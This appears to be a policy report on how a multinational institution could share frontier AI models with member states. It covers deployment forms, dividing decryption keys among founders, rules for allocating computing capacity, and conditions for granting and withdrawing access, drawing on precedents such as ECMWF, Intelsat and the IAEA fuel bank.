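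| Form | What the member can do | If the institution cuts it off | What the institution sees | What the institution can revoke | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, central site | Send requests; fine-tune with the tools on offer | Service ends at once | Every request, unless it limits itself | All access | One site to guard |
| Hosted, regional sites | The same, with faster answers and protection from local failures | Service ends at once | Every request, unless it limits itself | All access, unless a host seizes a site | A few sites to guard |
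| Licensed operator | Send requests, fine-tune and inspect | The current model keeps working | Operator's reports and inspection findings | The licence, support and later models | One site per operator, guarded by the operator |
| Sealed deployment | Send requests; fine-tune if the sealed software allows it | The model works until its permission expires | Whatever the agreed software reports | The permission to run, if the seal holds | Encrypted copies are useless; a broken seal exposes the weights |
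| Open weights | Send requests, fine-tune and inspect | The current model keeps working | Almost nothing | Later models only | Nothing left to steal |

The forms that best protect a member from being cut off are the ones the institution can supervise least, because protection and supervision both depend on who controls the machines that run the model. An institution that controls them can cut off a member for misusing the model, but it can also cut off a member for losing a political argument. It can't do either if the member controls the machines.

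Regional sites improve the bargain slightly, because they protect members from accidents without weakening supervision. Sealed deployment could improve it much more, because a long permission would protect the member for a known period while the seal prevented copying. But this requires a seal that a host government cannot break, and none exists yet.

### A key that needs six of nine holders

MacAskill proposes another way to share control, "if technically feasible". The institution would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the nine founding members, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

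Encrypting and storing the weights in this way is feasible. Because the weights are huge, the institution could encrypt them with a short key and divide only the key among the holders. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a well-known method for dividing a key in 1979. Suppose that any two holders should be able to recover the key. The institution draws a straight line whose height at zero is the key, and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point is not enough, because a line through it could have any height at zero.

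For six holders the institution uses a curve with five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

The key is *s*, and the nine founders receive the values *f*(1) to *f*(9). Any six values determine the curve. In the full method, which uses special arithmetic on a limited set of numbers, someone with only five values learns nothing about *s*. A thief would have to steal shares from six governments, and the founders could still recover the key if three of them lost their shares. If four refused to take part, nobody could open the file.

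MacAskill's voting rules would let the United States block any deployment, but any six of the other eight founders could combine their key shares and decrypt the weights. Deploying the model would then break the treaty, but in a crisis they could run it if they had an encrypted copy and enough machines outside the United States.

The protection ends once the institution uses the model. Chips cannot calculate with the encrypted file, so six founders must combine their shares and the machines must decrypt the weights. From then on, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy the weights, and a founder cannot undo this by withdrawing its share. A service that runs for months needs the founders' agreement only when it starts. Kill switches would let the founders stop the machines later, but would not erase any copies already made.

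The institution could reduce this risk by combining the two technologies. Each founder would check the attestation of a sealed machine and send its share of the key directly into the machine's protected area, so that no person saw the complete key. The founders would then have to agree again whenever the machine restarted or its permission ran out. The weights would still be only as safe as the sealed hardware.

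A divided key could also help a member that feared being cut off by one powerful government. The member could store an encrypted copy of the latest model at home and ask the other key holders to unlock it in an emergency. It would no longer depend on a foreign data centre or a single licensing office. But six founders would still have to agree, so the arrangement would not help a member that had quarrelled with most of the group.

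### Combining a national model with a hosted one

A member could receive different models in different forms, for example by holding the weights of a weaker model and using a stronger one as a hosted service. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that American policy could develop in a similar way, encouraging developers to publish models up to a certain level of capability while the most advanced ones stay protected.

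Even without a shared institution, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations combine at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, with an open model kept on machines in their own country. For critical work, organisations should regularly practise switching to the open model. Another withdrawal like the one in June 2026 would then "degrade capability rather than remove it".

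A ministry could also divide its work by sensitivity. The labour ministry, for example, could use the hosted model to analyse neighbouring countries' published employment laws and the national model to work on its own unpublished draft. *DICOMPUTE* argues that organisations should keep highly sensitive information on their own machines permanently, even where an outside service is cheaper.

For this mixture to be worthwhile, the institution must hand over its older models quickly. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so if the institution waited a year before releasing a model's weights to members, members could already download something better for free. If it released the weights after two months, members would have a real advantage, but so would anyone who stole them from the least secure operator. The institution would have a few months at most in which a model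 was safe enough to hand over and still worth having. That period would be longer if developers stopped publishing their best models.

The gap also varies by task. In the British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Even so, a country that had to fall back on Kimi K3 would defend itself with a weaker model than some attackers might have.

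A mixture does less for cyber defenders than for most ministries, because losing the strongest model during a crisis would harm defenders most. Defenders also handle some of the most sensitive information, such as unrepaired flaws in a country's power grid, which a government would hesitate to send to a hosted service. For such tasks, the institution could give its most trusted members a sealed copy with a long-lasting permission and accept some risk that the seal would fail.

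## How would access be divided among members, and what would others get?

A member that holds a copy of the weights can use the model as much as its own machines allow. Members of a hosted service share the institution's chips, and at busy times their civil services' combined demand may exceed capacity. The institution therefore needs a rule for dividing capacity among members. It also needs a policy on access for non-member states.

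Four institutions have faced similar problems: CERN, the satellite organisation Intelsat, EuroHPC (the European supercomputing programme behind the gigafactory tender) and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 23 member states fund.

| Institution | What it divides | Main rule | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Time on particle accelerators | Scientific merit | Published results |
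| EuroHPC | Time on supercomputers | Peer review of applications for the part that EuroHPC controls | Access for countries associated with certain EU programmes |
| ECMWF | Time on a supercomputer | Partly equal shares, partly shares by contribution | Forecasts under an open licence |
| Intelsat, until 2001 | Satellite service, and votes over it | Votes in proportion to use | The right to join |

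### Competing for time on merit

At CERN, physicists propose experiments, and committees of scientists judge which ones deserve accelerator time. Member states have no national quotas. CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* limits the laboratory to fundamental research, rules out work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. Publication makes competition easier for members to accept, because a country whose physicists are turned down still learns what the others discover.

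A labour ministry that lost its place to another country's tax office would learn nothing from the answers the tax office received, because they would be confidential. A committee would also struggle to rank the two requests, because governments have no agreed way to measure the merit of such work.

EuroHPC uses merit review for a wider range of users. It controls 35 per cent of the time on its smaller machines and up to 50 per cent on some larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Researchers, companies and public authorities can apply for this time, which is free. The division of time appears to reflect funding contributions. The European Union's regulation on the programme provides up to €3.1 billion if participating states at least match it. A state that wants to host a machine must commit to paying whatever part of the machine's lifetime cost EU funds don't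 cover.

EuroHPC JU says that a committee of scientists and engineers ranks regular-access applications by scientific and technical excellence. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, lists only two application deadlines for 2026, on 30 March and 4 September, and successful applicants may wait four months after the deadline to start. A ministry that missed the March deadline might not start until January 2027.

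A separate call for AI projects is faster. EuroHPC JU promises access within a month of each deadline. After technical and expert review, it makes awards in the order applications arrived, which favours organisations with staff who can write a good application quickly. EuroHPC JU also warns that high demand may make some parts of the machines unavailable.

Merit review would suit a minority of a shared institution's work, such as a project to translate a country's entire legal code. Ministries would need a guaranteed allowance for everyday requests. EuroHPC has a separate track for public administrations, but they still have to apply.

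The programme has also had to decide what a former member may use. British organisations remain eligible for time on several machines because money from the EU's 2014–2020 budget helped buy them, and the withdrawal agreement kept Britain in programmes under that budget. A shared institution could similarly let a departing state keep some access to equipment it helped pay for, but give it no claim on later purchases.

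EuroHPC's purpose is widening too. In January, the Council of the European Union amended the programme's rules through *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The change lets the EU pass its share of the gigafactories' computing time on to European start-ups, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). Members of a shared institution would similarly have to choose whether to reserve their capacity for public services or let companies use some of it.

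### The weather centre's formula

ECMWF guarantees each member a share of its supercomputer. ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025) divides the machine in three steps:

1. Members receive at least 25 per cent of the supercomputer. ECMWF uses the rest to produce forecasts and improve its methods.
2. Up to 10 per cent of the members' part goes to "Special Projects", which are research projects of general scientific interest.
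3. ECMWF divides 35 per cent of what remains equally among the members, and 65 per cent in proportion to their financial contributions.

The 35/65 split is in the version dated 13 May 2025. The council has since amended a companion document, ECMWF's *Guidelines for the Handling of Applications from Member States for Computer Time* (2025), and may have changed the split as well.

If there are *n* members and one of them pays a fraction *c* of the contributions, its share in the third step is

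0.35/*n* + 0.65*c*

A member that pays the average share of the budget, 1/*n*, receives the same share of computer time. Members that pay less than average receive a larger share of the time than they pay of the budget, and those that pay more receive a smaller share than they pay.

Today's formula gives the smallest members much more computing time than their contributions alone would earn them. ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) includes the 19 founding countries' provisional scale of contributions, under which West Germany was to pay 21.12 per cent of the budget and Luxembourg 0.12 per cent. With those contributions, today's formula would give West Germany about 15.6 per cent of the time and Luxembourg 1.9 per cent, or sixteen times its share of the budget. West Germany would get about a quarter less time than under a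 purely proportional rule.

The Convention bases contributions on national income, averaged over three years, so members don't choose how much to contribute. The larger part of the formula for computer time therefore favours countries with big economies. The council can temporarily reduce the contribution of a state with a low income per person, but this would also reduce the state's computer time.

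A state that joins late normally pays extra towards what the others have already spent. This is reasonable for a weather centre whose methods and archives stay useful for decades. It would be harder to justify for a frontier model, since a state that joined after two years would be paying for models that newer ones had surpassed.

Scientific advisers evaluate the Special Projects, which receive resources on merit, and the council approves them. No project may request more than 8 per cent of the resources available to Special Projects in a year, and ECMWF's *Special Project application* describes a 20 per cent reserve for late applicants and projects that run out of computing time. A shared institution could adopt both rules to prevent one large project from crowding out the others and to keep some resources for emergencies.

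ECMWF also spreads each member's allocation evenly over twelve months. During periods of very heavy use it can limit a member to twice its monthly share, and it takes back whatever members leave unused. A shared AI institution would have to balance demand over much shorter periods, because officials want answers within seconds, while a weather researcher's job can run overnight. Most officials in one time zone also start work at about the same hour, so a partnership that included Canada, Germany and Japan would use its chips more evenly than one confined to Europe.

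### A hypothetical: one hundred units and three members

Suppose an institution has 100 units of capacity left for its members after training and testing its own models. Three members divide these units, either by the weather centre's split or by a rule that accounts for population. For simplicity, one unit can meet the needs of 1 per cent of the members' combined population.

| Member | Contribution | Population | 35 units equally, 65 by contribution | Half equally, half by population |
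|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 50.7 | 26.7 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 18.2 | 41.7 |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding. Under the weather centre's split, A receives 11.7 units from the equal part and 39 from the contribution part. This gives A seven times as much capacity per person as C, compared with 1.6 times under the population rule. B receives nearly the same under either rule, so it would be a natural mediator.

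The rule for unused capacity matters almost as much as the formula. Under ECMWF's split, A needs only 20 units but receives 50.7, while C needs 50 and receives 18.2. If A and B return what they don't need, as ECMWF's members must, the institution has just enough to cover C's shortfall. But A could easily use its surplus, for example by offering it to companies. C would have no right to that surplus, so its ministries couldn't rely on it when planning. The population rule gives C a firmer guarantee, but A would pay 60 per cent of the costs for 26.7 per cent of the capacity.

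A might still save money by staying, because the members also share the cost of training. Suppose it costs $100 million a year to provide the 100 units, training costs *T* million, and A could provide its own units at the same price if it left. Under the population rule, staying is cheaper for A if

0.6(*T* + 100) < *T* + 26.7

which means that *T* must be more than about 83. Under the weather centre's split it need only exceed 23. The population rule therefore works financially for A only if training costs at least five-sixths as much as serving users.

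Earlier estimates put heavy use by ten civil services at $6.9 billion a year and the leading training run of 2028 at $6.6 billion. If three members with the shares of A, B and C had these costs, A would save about 4 per cent by remaining in the partnership under the population rule. It could save more by leaving and buying access from a company, if it trusted the supplier. A population rule is therefore easiest to sustain when big contributors lack good alternatives or value the partnership for other reasons.

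The voting rule would affect which formula the members chose. ECMWF's decisions on how to distribute its products need the support of two-thirds of its members, who must together provide two-thirds of the contributions. If the three members used this rule, B and C could not adopt the population formula against A's wishes, because together they pay only 40 per cent. A could not adopt its preferred formula alone either.

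### Paying in proportion to use

Intelsat's members invested in the satellites, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. Under the interim agreements of 1964, a member's votes depended on its use of the service. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the founders initially estimated use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which added American traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent.

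Its allies had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed at least 12.5 per cent of the votes beyond its own, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so European members could delay a launch but not block it for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

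The allies accepted American control partly because Europe lacked the technology to build a rival system, and partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the United States used the network. They also began to transfer the network's management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat, and created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the United States had wanted to exclude. Regional systems were competing with Intelsat by the 1980s. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" also starts with American dominance and a promise to renegotiate, but it bases votes on investment.

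If the three hypothetical members paid in proportion to use, A would no longer subsidise C, and no member would receive capacity it didn't need. But C would have to pay half the costs to use half the capacity. If it could afford only its present 10 per cent, it would have about 10 units for half the population. Payment by use shows which members want the service enough to pay for it, but low use could mean either that a member needs little or that it can't afford more.

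Intelsat reduced this problem by forbidding price discrimination. Competition pushed prices down on busy routes between rich countries, and Intelsat had to offer the same low prices in developing countries, where it would otherwise have charged much more. The founders had also committed to a single global system open to all states. The US government had strategic reasons to support this, as it wanted to bring satellite communications to developing countries before the Soviet Union did and expected the American telephone company AT&T to serve only developed countries if left to itself.

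Those reasons weakened as the Cold War ended and rich countries gained fibre-optic cables and other satellite systems. These countries largely stopped supporting Intelsat as a public body, and it became a private company in 2001. A shared AI institution might similarly offer poorer countries cheap access only while its main funders were competing with China for influence. Members could protect the subsidy by writing a fixed share of capacity for those countries into the treaty, which would be harder to change than an annual budget.

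### From selling forecasts to opening them

ECMWF used to charge users outside its member governments for its forecasts. *From Licensing to Open Access* (Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by ECMWF staff, reports that ECMWF had earned about €135 million in licence fees by 2025. The price depended on how many kinds of data a customer wanted, the size of the area and the resolution.

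Customers could not resell ECMWF's data. They could freely sell a product such as a weather chart, because nobody could recover the original data from it. If buyers could recover the data from a product, the customer could supply it only to identified buyers under controlled conditions. Some companies made trivial changes to the data so they could claim to be selling something new. ECMWF learned of many suspected violations from the companies' competitors, and the disputes took up a lot of staff time. In its terms for experimental AI forecasts, Google now draws almost the same distinction between products that allow the original data to be recovered and products that don't.

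A shared institution would probably have similar disputes. A company in a member state might resell access to the hosted model under its own name, or use its answers to train a cheaper competitor. The institution could ban the resale of raw access while allowing products built on the model, such as a tax-advice app. But enough answers from the app might also help someone train a copy, so the line between a product and a resold model would depend partly on how many answers the product gave.

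ECMWF solved the problem by allowing anyone to reuse and resell its data, a policy its council chose in December 2019. The members mostly agreed on the goal but worried they would have to pay more as licence income fell, so ECMWF reduced the charges in annual steps. Each year it lost less income than it had predicted, partly because customers spent their savings on faster or more reliable delivery. It completed the change on 1 October 2025, which it described as a year ahead of schedule.

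Six months later, fewer than 25 of the more than 480 organisations affected had ended their relationship with ECMWF. This is encouraging but early evidence, since some customers may not have reached the end of their contracts. Pidduck and colleagues count customers instead of revenue, so a company that moved to a much cheaper service still counts as retained.

ECMWF's new policy makes the data in its catalogue free, but customers who want the full volume may have to pay for distribution (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF produces more than 400 terabytes a day and could not afford to send all of it to everyone. Anyone can download a selection at a resolution of 25 kilometres without charge. ECMWF also sells four levels of service, which differ in technical support, flexibility and speed, although every customer can get the same forecasts. Member states still receive privileges that the open licence does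 not provide, such as supercomputer time and early access to experimental products.

A shared institution could sell outsiders access to the same model its members use, with lower limits and slower service. Free access would be more expensive to offer. Pidduck and colleagues point out that daily downloads of images from the American Landsat satellites rose more than a hundredfold after the government stopped charging for them in 2008. Sending another copy of an image costs little, but answering a hundred times as many requests to a model would take roughly a hundred times as much computing. The institution would need a limit for each country, or outsiders could soon take up its members' capacity.

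ECMWF's users keep asking for more even though its data is free. Those with six-hourly forecasts ask for hourly ones, and a few paying customers have demanded lower delivery charges on the grounds that the data is now free. ECMWF resists because its member states would have to make up the difference. These states already pay for forecasts that the whole world uses, although they also benefit from weather observations that other countries share. A shared AI institution would gain less from such an exchange, but non-members could still offer text in their languages or experts to check the model's answers.

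### States with few computers and few specialists

Access may achieve little in countries that lack infrastructure and skills. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that overcoming this would require an institution to learn what each country needs, educate people and help local businesses use the technology. This could take substantial resources, and the paper leaves open whether it would be an effective way to promote development.

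The weather forecasting centre ECMWF offers ready-made charts for people who don't program, adaptable software notebooks for those who can program a little, and raw data for specialists. It also provides free online courses. A shared AI institution could similarly adapt its service to users' skills, offering a finished assistant for clinics or benefit offices and direct access for software developers. The finished tools would probably matter most in countries where few officials could build their own.

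ECMWF gives members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, a 50 per cent discount on its paid services. It has also announced plans to remove all data and delivery charges on full-resolution forecasts for WMO members, in support of a United Nations campaign to extend early warnings of disasters to everyone. ECMWF has prepared a special dataset as part of an initiative that strengthens weather observation in developing countries, including through help with equipment. ECMWF's *Governance* also lists a co-operation agreement with an African meteorological centre that runs until 2030.

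ECMWF may waive delivery charges for up to three years for researchers who cannot pay them. It grants the waiver only for non-commercial projects with openly available results, and refuses if it would distort competition or help someone develop a commercial service. These conditions keep companies from posing as researchers. But an AI institution that copied them would exclude the local start-ups that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* considers necessary for development.

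The early results don't show whether open access helps poorer countries. Monthly downloads from ECMWF's own servers rose from 980 to 1,300 terabytes in the three months after October 2025. Downloads from Amazon's copy of the data were even higher, reaching over 1,850 terabytes by February 2026. But Pidduck and colleagues could not determine where the users were, because cloud companies don't report it. The increase could have come from African weather services or from energy traders in London. The operators of a hosted AI service could at least count requests by country, although they would need other evidence to learn whether the answers had improved a clinic or a school.

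Skills are not the main obstacle everywhere. Project Glasswing's expansion left out organisations in Africa and Latin America, however well trained their staff were.

Free access to computing would help poorer countries more than copies of old models would, since their governments may have no machines to run the copies on. At the prices assumed earlier, light use by a civil service of 50,000 people would cost $11 million a year. Serving ten such countries would cost as much as serving one member with 500,000 officials. The members could afford this, but they would also need to pay for training and local support, without which the service might go unused.

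### Why a model is harder to share than a forecast

ECMWF has begun to share models as well as forecasts. Its AI forecasting system is open source, and anyone with a modest amount of data on current weather can run it. Pidduck and colleagues expect this to shift attention from who can get the data to who can pay for computing. Likewise, if a shared institution published its model's weights, it would need to ration only the computers it provided for running the model.

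ECMWF can allow copying because a weather model has few dangerous uses and a forecast is out of date within days. A frontier model stays useful for months, and an older one may be enough for someone who wants to misuse it. CERN and Intelsat could give a user as much accelerator time or satellite capacity as their rules allowed without creating a rival supplier.

Military use is a harder problem. CERN can exclude it because members come to the laboratory for basic physics. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so Intelsat could concentrate on commercial service. Military and civilian uses of a frontier model are not separated in this way, so a ban on all military work might also exclude some of the cyber defence that gives states their strongest reason to want a shared model.

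Members would worry about how the others used their shares. Extra capacity for a neighbour's tax office would do them no harm, but they might worry if its army could use it. The institution could divide capacity for ordinary uses by formula and require separate approval for sensitive ones. A member's security agencies would then be less sure of access than its labour ministry.

The institution could use the model on behalf of non-members, for the protective purposes that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests. For example, its staff could examine the software that runs a non-member's power grid and send back only the repairs. The country would not need a frontier model or many specialists, but it would have to show its code to a foreign institution and trust the staff to report every flaw they found.

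## On what conditions could access be granted and withdrawn?

The American order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 took effect immediately and gave no specific details of the government's concern. States that had paid for a shared institution would expect to know in advance what qualifies a member for access, what it may do with the model, and how it could lose access. Other bodies have written such conditions for reactor fuel, monitoring data, virus samples and medical records, and some of their rules would suit a frontier model.

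### A fuel reserve of last resort

The IAEA keeps a stock of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear power stations, at a metallurgical plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan. A country that fears losing its suppliers may decide to enrich uranium itself, using equipment that can also make material for bombs. The reserve gives it one less reason to do so. According to the Arms Control Association (2015), the fuel bank began with an offer of $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, made through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, on condition that the IAEA raise another $100 million. By May 2009 the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had given or pledged more than that. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010. The IAEA owns and controls the stock and Kazakhstan operates the site, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel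 bank' agreements*. Russia also had to agree to let the fuel cross its territory.

The IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank* sets five conditions for a withdrawal:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a power plant.
- The country cannot get fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report concluded that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
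- The IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards problem in the country.
- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will also cover the new fuel.

The agency's Director General decides whether a request qualifies, and the requesting country pays the full cost of restocking the bank. NTI, which helped fund the scheme, sees formal criteria and a final decision by the Director General as a precedent for later fuel arrangements.

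Officials can check the safeguards conditions against existing documents. An earlier proposal would have required the Director General to make a harder judgement, whether a supply had failed for technical or commercial reasons, which did not count. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) doubted that he could do this, since the IAEA doesn't know the commercial terms of fuel contracts and has no competence to rule on whether the parties have met them. The present criteria refer only to exceptional circumstances. A model-sharing agreement should likewise let a member that missed a new model, as Britain missed Mythos 5.1, claim a substitute without having to prove whether the developer or its government had refused.

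The condition about open safeguards problems is harsher, because a country can lose its eligibility while the board is still considering an unproven accusation. This caution is reasonable for uranium, but in an AI institution it would let any member that could get a complaint onto the agenda freeze a rival's access.

The bank received its uranium in 2019, and no country has publicly reported drawing on it. That could mean that the reserve reassures countries, or simply that the fuel market works. Without a known case, nobody can tell how quickly the agency would act. A power station refuels every year or two, so it could probably wait several weeks for a decision, whereas a ministry can lose access to a hosted model within hours. An AI reserve would therefore have to approve its members in advance. Using the model would not deplete the reserve, but someone would have to pay to keep chips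 ready for an emergency.

Another arrangement, a draft model agreement published by the IAEA, would have the supplying state promise not to interrupt deliveries. The supplier could demand only compliance with its international obligations and its published export licensing standards. If a shared institution hosted an American model under such a promise, the US government would have to cite a published standard before it stopped the service. It could still rewrite its standards, but it would have to do so openly.

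### Monitoring data for signatories and scientists

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already collects data from more than 300 monitoring facilities. Every state that has signed the treaty has a right to all the data and analysis, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Computers issue automatic lists of possible events after one, four and six hours, and analysts issue a checked bulletin within two days. Radioactive particles and gas may take days or weeks to reach a sensor, so evidence that an explosion was nuclear can arrive much later. Each state, rather than the centre, judges whether a country has tested a bomb, so each needs the same evidence as the others.

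A shared AI institution could send safety test results, fault warnings and theft reports to every member at the same time, regardless of how much each had paid, even though it could not offer them all the same computing capacity. A small country whose benefit office relies on the model needs to hear about a fault as soon as the largest contributor does. It may also need help understanding the warning. The CTBTO gives states with few specialists a ready-made software package, the "NDC in a box", and trains their staff to use it.

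Scientists outside the system have no such right, but they can apply for data free of charge. Under the rules in the CTBTO's *vDec*, they must describe their project, and everyone taking part must sign a confidentiality contract. The CTBTO then supplies only the data the study needs, for a particular period and region. Researchers may publish their findings, but they may not publish the raw data or pass it to anyone else. An AI institution could offer similar contracts to universities in non-member states. For example, a team studying crop diseases could have access to the model for six months, with a quota suited to the study.

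The treaty also lets the conference of member states restrict or suspend a state's rights if that state has failed to meet a request to correct a problem, according to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website. The treaty has not entered into force, so the conference has never used this power in a real dispute. The procedure seems slow for a frontier model, which could do a lot of damage while a government drafted its reply. An AI agreement would need a faster emergency measure as well.

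### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Fuel and monitoring data flow mostly in one direction, from the institution to its members. The World Health Organization (WHO) instead runs an exchange. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding samples of a dangerous bird flu virus because companies could use them to develop vaccines it might not be able to afford. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework under which countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that want the samples promise something in return.

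Under the WHO standard contract, a manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine output, as the company produces it
- reserve at least 10 per cent of that output for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
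- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license its intellectual property to those manufacturers or to the WHO without royalties

The 10 per cent figures are negotiable between 5 and 20 per cent. A company that chose both vaccine commitments at the standard rate would promise the WHO a fifth of its output, while one that chose the two licensing commitments would promise no doses. This flexibility makes it easier for companies to sign, but it makes the WHO's vaccine supply harder to predict. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so the WHO has not yet had to collect on these commitments.

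The contract is much less specific about disputes and termination. Unresolved disputes go to binding arbitration, but the parties must agree on the conditions, as well as on duration, termination, liability and governing law. That may be manageable for the WHO and a vaccine company, which can negotiate for months before a pandemic. But a labour ministry planning to rebuild its services around a model would need to know the grounds for termination before it signed.

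The framework also covers some companies that benefit from a sample without handling it. Except in exceptional cases, a recipient may pass material on only to someone who has signed a contract with the WHO. In May 2019 the member states amended a footnote to make clear that some indirect uses also require a contract, according to the second edition of the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*. A model-sharing agreement would similarly have to cover companies that train their own models on the shared model's answers.

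After covid-19, the WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other diseases. Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO put to its assembly in May 2025, sets a target for each participating manufacturer to provide the WHO with 20 per cent of its output of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. That would include a donation of at least 10 per cent of output. The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need. Unlike the influenza contract, Article 12 would not let a participating manufacturer substitute licences for doses. But it left the terms of access and the definitions, including that of "participating manufacturer", to an annex that did not yet exist.

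The annex is still unfinished. States can sign the agreement only once the assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The assembly had expected to consider the text in May 2026 but extended the talks by a year. In November 2026, after a ninth round, negotiators reported "significant progress" and planned three more rounds before the following May, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the May 2027 target. The reports of progress come from the people running the talks, and states have already missed one deadline.

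The main disagreement is about when a user of the data should take on obligations. Poorer countries want guarantees that they will receive the products developed from what they share. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to applying full obligations to early research, whatever its purpose. They feared that this would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to get data elsewhere. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), wealthy countries point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the covid-19 virus's genome and vaccine developers could start work almost immediately.

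The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, argues that the annex can't oblige states to share while letting companies choose whether to join. Article 12 supports this, because it puts sharing and benefits "on an equal footing". The phrase does not settle whether a student who downloads one sequence needs the same contract as a vaccine manufacturer. A compromise could require everyone to identify themselves and accept basic terms, and impose larger obligations once someone sells a product.

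The African countries' proposal would leave samples and raw data under the control of the countries that provide them, and give users access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both include binding contracts and permanent identifiers that let people trace a sample and the data derived from it. According to Buder, the identifier would provide the technical means of enforcing an obligation but would not itself create one.

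A shared AI institution that postponed its conditions of access could face the same deadlock as the Pandemic Agreement, which states still cannot sign eighteen months after adopting it. However, KBIA reports that countries got the votes for the agreement only by postponing the most contentious details. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy network that supports poorer countries, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. A group of nine or ten states would reach agreement more easily than the WHO's full membership, so it would have less excuse for signing first and settling the conditions later.

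The influenza bargain also suggests that, in return for the most capable models, members could agree to warn each other early of any flaws the models help them find in widely used software. This would help members with few security experts. Some members would resist, since intelligence agencies keep certain flaws secret to exploit them.

### Weather data with and without conditions

Weather services have sorted their data into free and conditional categories since 1995, when members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) adopted Resolution 40. The resolution required free exchange of "essential" data and let countries restrict the commercial re-export of "additional" data, because some national weather services sold forecasts and did not want foreign companies to use the services' data to undercut them.

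In October 2021 the World Meteorological Congress approved the WMO (2021) resolution on exchanging Earth system data. In the wording the WMO published when its executive council endorsed the policy, members "shall" provide core data free and without restrictions, and "should" also provide recommended data. A member therefore breaks a rule if it withholds core data, but not if it withholds recommended data. Core data include what countries need to protect life and property. A draft WMO technical standard treats core data as fully open but lets providers control access to recommended data.

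The specific duties are set out in the WMO's technical regulations instead of in a full list of datasets in the policy, so the Congress can update them without rewriting the policy (WMO, 2021). A treaty on AI would need a similar division, because AI capabilities change much faster than weather instruments. The treaty could define tiers in general terms, and a technical annex could list the models and functions in each. Members could then move last year's most restricted model to a lower tier once equally capable open models had appeared.

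The WMO's way of deciding what is core would be harder to copy. The weather data that protect the most lives are rarely dangerous, so the WMO can make them free. With a frontier model, the same function may be both protective and dangerous, as Mythos's ability to find software flaws showed. An agreement therefore needs to classify functions by danger and separately specify which public services must never lose access.

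### Rules for genomes and health records

Medical archives have more experience judging individual users. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stores people's genetic data in controlled archives. To get access, a researcher must describe their project, and their employer must share responsibility for it. An NIH committee checks that the project fits what the study participants agreed to. Approval normally lasts a year, after which the researcher must report on the work and apply to continue. The European Genome-phenome Archive leaves decisions about access to committees named by the institutions that deposited the data.

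Researchers can lose access even if they have followed the rules. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in six countries, including China and Russia, from its controlled data archives. The ban covered everyone at those institutions, however they had handled the data, because the American government considered the countries a security risk. A shared AI institution could admit states that have similar conflicts with each other, so its agreement would have to specify whether a member could lose access over a dispute unrelated to the model.

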